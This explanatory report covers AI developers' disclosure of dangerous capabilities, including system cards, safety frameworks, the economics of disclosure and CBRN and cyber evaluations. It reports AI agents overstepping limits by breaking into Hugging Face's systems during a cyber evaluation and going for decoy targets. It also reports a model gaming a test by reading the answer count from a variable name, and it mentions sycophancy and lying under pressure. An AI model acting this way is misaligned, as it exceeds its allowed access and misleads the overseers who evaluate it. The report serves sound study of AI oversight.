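# Voluntary disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities and its reach across jurisdictions

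## What developers disclose and how the practice began

Companies that build large AI models test some of them for the ability to cause severe harm, and several publish part of what they find. They check whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, break into computer systems, or speed up AI research. Some also measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some companies call this a model card or model report.

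A capability disclosure is a developer's publication of specific results about a named model's dangerous capabilities or misbehavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model the San Francisco company released in September 2026, contains several. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. It also reports that the model is far from able to replace the company's own researchers.

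### What does not count

A general claim that a company tested its model is not a capability disclosure, because outsiders need figures to compare models or notice a decline. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but gives no figure for this claim. Two days earlier, in a post titled *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%.

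A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of danger defined in advance that triggers stronger safeguards. It is not a disclosure either, because it contains rules rather than results, and a company can publish one without the other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit and a panel of experts grade nine developers, lists no published framework for Alibaba Cloud but credits it with more transparent disclosure of misaligned tendencies than its peers. xAI has a framework, but the index has no data from the company on its models' AI research ability.

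An incident report describes something that happened, such as when OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the event, with decoy targets placed around the hardest tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol went for the decoys in 56% of the simulated runs and Astra in none. The 56% figure is a capability disclosure, of the kind that concerns misbehaviour.

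Some reports go only to officials. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the bill at length. These summaries may matter a good deal for safety, but customers, rival companies and foreign governments don't see them.

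### Four capabilities and a behaviour

Developers usually assess chemical and biological dangers together, and many add radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. The main measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Under OpenAI's thresholds, which METR reproduces, a model is "High" in this area if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a person once connected to laboratory equipment.

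In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. AI self-improvement, a model's ability to do or speed up the research that produces better models, is a less direct danger. The worry is that AI progress, including in other dangerous skills, could become too fast for anyone to oversee. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level includes achieving a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that one took in 2024, sustained for several months.

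These are capabilities, so they are judged by what the model can do at its best. A threshold makes sense for them because an attacker using a model above it may no longer need scarce expertise. Sycophancy is a behaviour, so it is judged by how often a model flatters people in ordinary use. Its harm builds up over many conversations, and there is no obvious score at which a company should stop a release. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, lists a sycophancy test but sets no limit for it. The same passage does set a limit for lying, a related behaviour. xAI will deploy a model only if it lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. Thresholds for behaviour are therefore possible, but developers have mostly not written one for sycophancy.

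### One result, from test to page

OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyber skills is a good case to follow, because the company published most of the steps. The rule existed beforehand. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. There are two ways to be Critical in cybersecurity. With no person helping, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity against many hardened critical systems that are in actual use; or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

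By 10 August 2026, OpenAI had concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then ran more tests, which it described on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to build exploits for known flaws. This score may overstate Astra's ability, since the flaws and their solutions may have been in its training data. OpenAI had the same concern, so it assembled 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. In this test, Astra got its own code to run far more often than Sol did, while producing much less output, and it also found and used two zero-days.

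Experts then directed the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host machine when the browser opened an HTML file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

No score determines a level by itself. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a person he designates decides. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the post describes only one browser and one operating system in detail, so the final step was a judgement. It was a cautious one, since it obliged the company to hold back parts of the work. Critics have noticed the same looseness at Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi wrote about that company's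 November 2026 card that close calls remain "a function of vibes", and he asked what higher number would have crossed the second biology threshold, though he agreed that the model had not crossed it.

OpenAI announced the Critical designation on 1 September and published the full system card with the release on 3 September. OpenAI disclosed in a single line of the earlier post that the Astra results shown there came from a special access programme for defensive security work, not from the default version. The results show what the model can do with restrictions eased, which is more than an ordinary customer would get from it.

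Cards differ in layout, but OpenAI's are organized by risk category. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists eight named tests under the biological and chemical heading, followed by sections on cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards.

### How hard the tester tried, and what stays out

A test result depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Refusals are the most obvious obstacle. A model that refuses all questions about pathogens will fail a test on pathogens even if it has learned the material, and someone may later recover the ability by finding a jailbreak or by stealing the model's parameters and retraining it. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Opus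 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model.

Even thorough testing gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. OpenAI's policy is to test with the highest settings, almost no refusals and the best supporting software available, and still to treat any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A low score on a card is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the developer obtained it. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey have a clause on elicitation. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the helpful-only result also approximates what the public can do with the model, because users can train the refusals away themselves.

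Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, because publishing a true finding can help someone do harm, a risk known as an information hazard. Had OpenAI published the details of Astra's two zero-days before the software's maintainers could repair them, it would have helped the attackers it was warning about. OpenAI's policy allows it to redact or summarise results to protect either safety or intellectual property, and readers cannot tell which reason explains an omission. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details should stay confidential, but object that public information rarely covers the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose giving independent auditors access to the confidential material.

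### From model cards to safety frameworks

Disclosure documents for AI models predate the concern with catastrophic risk. In the late 2010s, researchers at Google proposed model cards, short documents describing a trained model's intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 acknowledges in a footnote that it drew on model cards, but it is much closer to a danger assessment.

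More than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4, some using a version with minimal safeguards. They found that it shortened research on weapons questions, in some cases by several hours, and readily re-engineered some harmful compounds already described online, but they could not get it to design new ones. It explained some software flaws but "performed poorly" at building exploits, the task at which Astra got a perfect score three and a half years later. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI mentioned sycophancy only in a footnote.

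The card had two weaknesses that later cards only partly fixed. It set no thresholds, so no finding automatically led to action. It also included little about method. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), neither the card nor the testers the magazine contacted gave details of the specific tests.

The thresholds came from company frameworks, an idea METR introduced in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to write one. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

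Only nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development, so the count somewhat overstates the practice. Meta's covered cyber, chemical and biological danger but had no separate threshold for AI research, while Cohere's dealt with risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Magic, a small coding company, promised full tests for dangerous capabilities only once its models passed a set score on a programming benchmark. G42 would presume a model safe if it scored below an outside model already judged to be under the threshold. Rules like these may be sensible for a company behind the frontier, but they can mean that it has a framework and no test results to publish.

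Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from the September 2023 version to version 3.4. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two cards from the same developer may therefore be based on different rules.

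Meanwhile, models began to reach these levels. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry at its launch in July 2025 (*ChatGPT agent System Card*), and first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as the company's first external release at the High level for AI self-improvement.

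### Who the developers are, and what is still voluntary

Nine companies make up most of the field that the Future of Life Institute follows. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are Chinese, and Mistral is French. In the institute's July 2026 edition, all five American-owned companies had published frameworks and the three Chinese companies had none. The institute advised Mistral to publish a full one. Companies from other countries have also published frameworks, and METR's twelve include Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. Mistral and Zhipu had both signed the Seoul pledge but had not yet published a framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

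By late 2026, disclosure is no longer entirely voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Europe and other American states have their own rules or codes. But developers still control most of the content, since they define the thresholds, pick most of the tests, and decide how hard to push the model and how many figures to publish. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so it excludes everyday sycophancy. The Future of Life Institute notes that the five American-owned companies issued their fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent publishing was voluntary.

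## What economic theory predicts about who will disclose

In the early 1980s, economists concluded that companies would reveal what they know about their own products, even bad news, without a law requiring it. Later work found several conditions under which companies stay silent, and most of these conditions hold for AI developers to some degree.

### Why silence should unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why a seller who cannot lie will disclose quality. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may leave the label blank or write something vague, but may not lie. A seller with three apples would earn more by writing "at least three" than by writing nothing, so a sensible buyer who sees a blank label concludes that the box is empty. In the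 same way, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Buyers will pay only for the lowest number consistent with a vague label, so the seller does best to print the exact number. Grossman proved this for a monopolist with no repeat customers, the seller with the most to gain from misleading people.

Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which each round of disclosure gives others a reason to disclose. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 show their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by showing theirs too. The average of the silent students then drops to 2.45, more of them come forward, and the process repeats until it reaches the lowest grade. Applied to safety results, the theory predicts that the safest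 developer publishes first and only the least safe has no reason to follow.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more by selling more. He can withhold data but cannot falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. The game has another stable outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom set this outcome aside because a buyer has no good reason to ignore precise information. It is harder to dismiss for AI, since many people who use a chatbot will never open its system card.

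### Which assumptions fail for AI

The argument requires claims that outsiders can check easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Results from dangerous-capability tests fall somewhere between the two. Outsiders can run a public benchmark on a released model, but they cannot repeat a test on the helpful-only version unless the model is open-weight.

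Even a figure that everyone believes may be hard to interpret. Dutta and Trueman (2002) studied managers who can prove facts but not what those facts imply for the company's value, and so cannot be sure how investors will interpret them. A developer that reports its model's high score on a virology test has the same problem. Some readers will conclude that the developer is candid, some that the model is dangerous, and some that it is a good product.

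Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside an AI company can verify such a statement from the company. Milgrom also examined a related case in which the buyer can absorb only a limited number of results. The salesman then reports his best ones, and the buyer infers that each omitted result is no better than the weakest one reported. Developers choose most of the tests in their system cards, so a reader should probably make the same inference. But this inference requires knowing which tests the developer could have reported, and most readers don't know that.

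Grossman argued that a disclosure law adds nothing when disclosure is free and buyers know what to ask, but that it may help with something like a house, which has so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know where to begin. In this respect, an AI model is much more like a house than a box of apples. He also warned that a broad legal duty to disclose can lead sellers to release so much material to protect themselves from lawsuits that buyers can no longer judge quality from it.

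Where buyers can't check quality at all, Grossman's alternative is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product fails. This works for a car that breaks down, but it would do little for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because no developer could pay for the damage.

### When publishing is costly

Grossman acknowledged that his theorem fails when disclosure costs money, and in 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens in that case. For an AI developer, the disclosure cost is any harm it suffers from publishing, such as lost secrets, lost sales, legal exposure or official displeasure.

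A simple model based on Smith's notes shows how much this matters. Each developer knows its own safety quality, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Outsiders pay a developer an amount equal to the quality they expect it to have. Publishing proves the exact quality and costs the developer c.

A developer of quality x therefore earns x − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, it earns the average quality of all the silent developers. If every developer below a threshold T stays silent, that average is T/2. A developer at the threshold earns the same either way, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. Only developers of quality above 2c publish.

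When c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and 80% of developers publish. The threshold rises to 0.8 when c is 0.4, so only 20% publish. Once c reaches 0.5, nobody publishes. The share of developers who disclose can therefore be four times as high in one country as in another where developers are equally safe, purely because publishing costs more in the second country.

Silence also means something different in each country. Silent developers have an average quality of 0.1 in the low-cost country and 0.4 in the high-cost one, compared with 0.5 for all developers. If publishing costs a foreign company more than an American one, an American buyer may be wrong to judge the two equally harshly for staying silent. In both countries, though, developers who publish are still safer than those who don't, by 0.5 on average.

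Disclosure does not make developers richer as a group. Outsiders pay 0.5 on average whether or not developers disclose, and publishing costs reduce that by 0.08 per developer in both countries. Smith notes that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, though society may benefit from information that is costly for the firm to release. Profit alone thus cannot easily explain an industry-wide agreement to publish more.

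The example assumes that outsiders pay in full for safety, which is doubtful for AI. A company that buys a coding assistant gains little from the assistant's refusal to help with pathogens, because the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. If outsiders pay for only half of any difference in safety, a cost of 0.1 has the same effect as a cost of 0.2, and the share that publishes falls from 80% to 60%. If they pay for only a fifth, nobody publishes. A company's market position may therefore matter as much as its country. Banks and government agencies are likely to ask a supplier about security, but people who download a free model can't reward a safer one by paying more for it.

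Smith mentions a common criticism, that the cost of disclosure should vary between firms. Bad results probably create more legal exposure than good ones. This changes little in the example, because the developers with the worst results are silent anyway and only the cost to those near the threshold affects who discloses. It would matter more if costs rose with quality. If the safest developers have the most valuable methods to protect, some of them will be silent too, and outsiders will learn less from silence.

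Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that a firm loses more by withholding information when that information is more precise, which lowers its threshold for disclosure. Better and more standardised tests should therefore lead developers to disclose more results, even if the cost of publishing stays the same.

### When nobody knows whether a company tested

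Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, proposed a theory of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would cost the firm nothing. In it, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Now suppose the same developers can publish for free, but only half have tested their models, and the other half cannot prove that they haven't. The silent group then consists of all the untested developers, whose quality averages 0.5, and the tested developers with poor results. A tested developer publishes if its result is better than the average quality of this group. The threshold for publishing, T, must therefore equal that average, which gives T² + 2T = 1, so T is about 0.41.

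About 59% of developers with results publish them, which is 29% of all developers. Roughly 70% of the silent developers never tested. The rest are hiding results that average 0.21, but outsiders value those results at 0.41, about twice their actual value.

As testing spreads, a company with bad results finds it harder to stay silent and pass as untested. If 90% of developers hold results, the threshold for publishing falls to 0.24, and about 76% of those with results publish. Evidence that a particular company has tested has the same effect, and this includes a safety framework that promises specific tests. If a company makes such a promise and then publishes no results, outsiders have more reason to suspect a bad result than if it had promised nothing. This also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

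Dye's theory has the awkward implication that developers usually gain from testing as long as they can hide bad results. Before seeing its result, a developer that tests can expect to earn 0.59, because it will publish a good result and hide a poor one. A developer that doesn't test earns 0.41. Testing is worthwhile unless it costs more than the difference, about 0.17.

Now suppose that a law requires developers to publish every result they hold but does not require them to test. If they all obey, a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, and outsiders pay it the overall average of 0.5. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, so it also expects to receive 0.5 on average. Testing therefore gains it nothing, and if testing costs anything, developers do better under this law by not testing.

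A duty to act on results also discourages testing, since a developer that never looks for a dangerous capability avoids the expense of safeguarding against it. Weak testing may be even more tempting than no testing, because a developer that puts little effort into elicitation can truthfully publish a low danger score, which looks better than silence. Dye's theory does not cover this case because it assumes that managers either know the truth or know nothing.

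*Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye 2013) assumes that firms with a legal duty to disclose still compare the cost of complying with the penalty they would pay if caught. For AI developers, the size of the penalty depends on the jurisdiction.

The theory predicts that safer companies will publish more when outsiders don't yet know their results, but it doesn't predict that a company will publish more because it already has a reputation for safety. Smith shows that in a common version of Dye's model, where quality follows a bell curve, raising a firm's known average quality does not change how often it discloses, because outsiders expect more of it and the threshold for disclosure rises to match.

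Smith reports that managers of ordinary companies disclose bad earnings news more often than the standard models can explain, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on these theories. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Both motives could apply to AI developers, but the worked examples include neither.

Tests published by outsiders can also affect whether a developer discloses. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosure is costly, one party's disclosure can substitute for another's, and better outside information can leave the audience worse off. A developer that expects a government institute to test its model may therefore decide not to disclose. When concealment is costly instead, one party's disclosure can encourage another's. To (2005)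 found that a party may withhold good news for fear of looking too eager, in which case it benefits if a third party announces the news.

### What rivals do with the information

This section has so far considered disclosure to buyers and investors, but competitors read system cards too. When a developer reports that its model is close to a dangerous capability, competitors also learn how far ahead that developer is.

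Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined how such knowledge affects safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

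The authors solved this game for three states of knowledge. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Conditions | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, capability matters little (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

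In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. A team without that knowledge picks a moderate level of safety, while one that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the two leading teams. The leader can be careful if the runner-up is far behind, but must cut safety if the runner-up is close. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the first row and safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less.

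Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of a race between two states, better performance raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead helps. If decisiveness is very high, the leader almost always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' version. When it is lower, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap take fewer risks, and this outweighs the extra risk from those that discover they are level. The paper cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

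It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, and much less decisive when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. New AI models are mostly iterations, which suggests that publishing could be dangerous. But a company that is a few months behind can still win customers and catch up, so a small lead may not be worth much.

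The effect of disclosure also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a state that is behind holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. A leading state should therefore do little harm by revealing its lead to a fairly friendly rival that is far behind.

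These race models have limited relevance to system cards, because they deal with information about a developer's capability, not how careful it is. Rivals already learn a good deal about a released AI model by using it, and a card adds details of testing and safeguards, which neither race model covers. The race models apply better to announcements about unreleased AI models. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, customers did not yet have the model, so competitors may have learned something about OpenAI's lead.

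*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a feared scenario in which a company announces a breakthrough and its competitors rush out their own releases, cutting planned safety evaluations short. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also affects disclosure, by promoting secrecy and so weakening public debate about the risks, but neither paper measures the effect it describes.

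The danger of shared information does not make secrecy a good general policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and in their model less enmity always means less risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, a developer or state gains by showing that it is not cutting corners, and credible test results are one way to show it.

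### When danger is a selling point

A developer that reports a dangerous capability also reveals that its model is powerful, so the report can serve as an advertisement when the same capability is useful to customers. Someone who wants to repair software needs a model that can find flaws in it, and a model that speeds up AI research is probably an excellent programmer. Knowledge that could help a poisoner may also help a drug company.

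This reverses part of the unravelling argument. Buyers who want capability will take silence about cyber skill as a sign of weakness, so the developers with the highest scores have the most reason to publish. A developer with lower scores may stay silent because its results are unimpressive, while regulators may worry that it is hiding something.

Rivals' reactions strengthen the incentive to disclose in some cases and weaken it in others. In Smith's account of competition between producers, a firm discloses good news that leads its rivals to produce less, such as its own major technical progress. It withholds good news that would draw them into the market, such as strong demand for a product they could all make. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could discourage a competitor that cannot match it, or it could show every competitor that the skill is within reach and worth pursuing.

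Companies will also want to limit how much danger they advertise. Smith describes 1990 work by Alfred Wagenhofer on a firm whose good news might provoke an outside party into an action that harms it. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate values. Similarly, an AI developer would like its model to seem powerful enough to impress customers but not so powerful that a government restricts it. Publishing strong safeguards alongside a high danger score is a natural way to satisfy both audiences.

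Marketing cannot fully explain what developers publish. The Critical designation obliged OpenAI to hold back some of Astra's abilities, which is a large sacrifice to make for publicity. Developers also publish results that are harder to boast about, such as those on sycophancy and those from tests in which a model deceives people or attacks systems it was not asked to touch. But some apparently frank disclosures favor the product on sale. OpenAI's decoy and cyber jailbreak results made Astra look better because the bad numbers were for Sol, the older model.

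### Predictions that evidence could test

The theories often all predict that some companies will stay silent, so counting silent companies cannot show which theory is right. Chinese developers' lower rate of publication, for instance, could result from higher costs, less testing, or customers who pay less for safety. More specific observations would help distinguish between the theories.

- If disclosure costs explain the gap between countries, companies should publish more when those costs fall, even if their models have not changed. Outside tests should also find that silent companies in high-cost countries are safer than silent companies in low-cost ones.
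- Within one country, outside tests should find silent developers' models less safe on average than those of developers that publish. If there is no difference, buyers are probably not rewarding safety enough for silence to mean much.
- If uncertainty about testing is the main cover for silence, proof that a company holds results should bring them out. Employees' accounts, or a rule that makes companies list the tests they ran, could supply the proof.
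- A law that compels publication but not testing should lead to fewer tests, or to tests with less effort at elicitation.
- Selective reporting predicts that a test will vanish from a developer's cards when the newest model does worse on it. Honest retirement is the main alternative, since developers also drop tests that have become too easy.
- If danger reports serve as marketing, developers should give more detail on cyber and research skills than on sycophancy or failed safeguards, and should publish bad figures mostly for models they are about to replace.
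- The race models predict that a disclosure will shorten safety testing at companies just behind the leader and have little effect on those far behind. Release dates and the length of test periods would show this, where developers publish them.

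## Developers' own tests for chemical, biological and cyber danger

To test whether a model can break into a computer, developers can let it attack one on an isolated network. They can't test a model's help with a biological weapon by building one, so they measure the knowledge and skills an attacker would need. As models have improved, cyber results have therefore become more definite and biological results harder to interpret.

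The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes current practice among large AI developers, whose non-profit association published it. A company usually starts by comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, the company tests for specific skills that experts think most attackers lack, such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. If the model has those skills, the company can simulate a large part of an attack, using people with and without access to the model. Each step takes more resources than the one before and is a better guide to real danger.

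Companies still assess some of their strongest models simply by comparing them with earlier ones. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than its earlier model Mythos 5, and chose safeguards for Opus 5 accordingly. If Anthropic misjudged the risk from Mythos 5, it probably misjudged the risk from Opus 5 as well.

### Question sets

Question sets are the cheapest biological tests. OpenAI believes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory know-how, so the four sets it used to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had High capability in biology all test troubleshooting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results, with marks based on human experts' scores.

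| Question set | Questions | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Tacit knowledge is what people learn through lab work and rarely write down. On the tacit knowledge questions, Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and it refused or sidestepped about 16 questions. OpenAI counts these as correct to get an upper limit of 54. SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the virology questions, excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Without either adjustment, Astra would score below the expert mark.

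Astra passed three of the four marks, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. But the company thinks current models may have saturated the tacit knowledge and unpublished protocol sets, making the questions too easy to distinguish between models. Anthropic had the same problem with a version of the virology test in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, because an earlier model had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. Most multiple-choice biology tests that developers describe publicly have saturated quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

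A pass on an easy test is much less informative than a fail. Suppose one model in ten would give a novice real help with a weapon, and 95% of those models pass a question set, but so do 60% of the harmless ones. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 15%, while a fail lowers it to about 1%. Question sets were therefore useful for clearing weak models, but they become less useful as more models pass.

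### Long tasks and expert testers

Question sets test the steps of a project separately, but an attacker would have to complete all of them. Anthropic's long virology tasks require a model to plan a whole piece of laboratory work using software tools. The company used these tasks to decide whether its 2025 models needed ASL-3 protections, its safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. A score below 50% would count against needing the protections, a score above 80% would count in favour, and a score in between would call for more tests.

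Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. These tasks reveal planning mistakes that a quiz would miss. However, graders mark a written plan that nobody carries out, so a high score doesn't show that a person could follow the plan successfully.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't always raise its score. The finished versions of Anthropic's models scored higher than the helpful-only versions on one of the virology tasks. OpenAI found small differences in both directions when it tested Astra on biological design. It therefore makes sense for developers to test both versions and report the higher score.

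Tests for new weapons are harder to design, because a realistic test could itself produce dangerous knowledge. OpenAI uses harmless substitute tasks, such as predicting how changes to a well-studied human protein affect what it does. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. OpenAI set the thresholds itself, with advice from outside experts, and admits that three of them were difficult to set. It also retired an older test after discovering a leak. The model was not supposed to know how many of five candidates were correct, but some earlier versions of Astra worked it out from a variable name in the test software.

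In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and look for places where it would help an attacker. Staff of the consulting firm Deloitte did this with Anthropic's models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors serious enough to stop many attackers. Experts can notice help that no question set covers, but this exercise had no pass mark, and different experts might have reached a different conclusion. Experts can also spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so a novice may get less out of the same model.

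Developers publish much less about chemical weapons. In 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on British and American government institutes. OpenAI uses its biology results to rate its combined biological and chemical category, so a High rating in that category mostly reflects what the model can do in biology.

### Anthropic's planning trial

An uplift trial tests whether people with access to an AI model do better at a task than people without it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

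In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each average by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All participants made errors that would have caused their plans to fail.

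Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would significantly increase it. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

This caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic reported plus or minus 13 points for both the control average and the Opus 4 average, but didn't explain the figure in its account of the trial. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If so, with nine people in each group, the standard error of each average (the typical error from having so few people) is 13/√9, or 4.3 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.3² + 4.3²), or 6.1 points.

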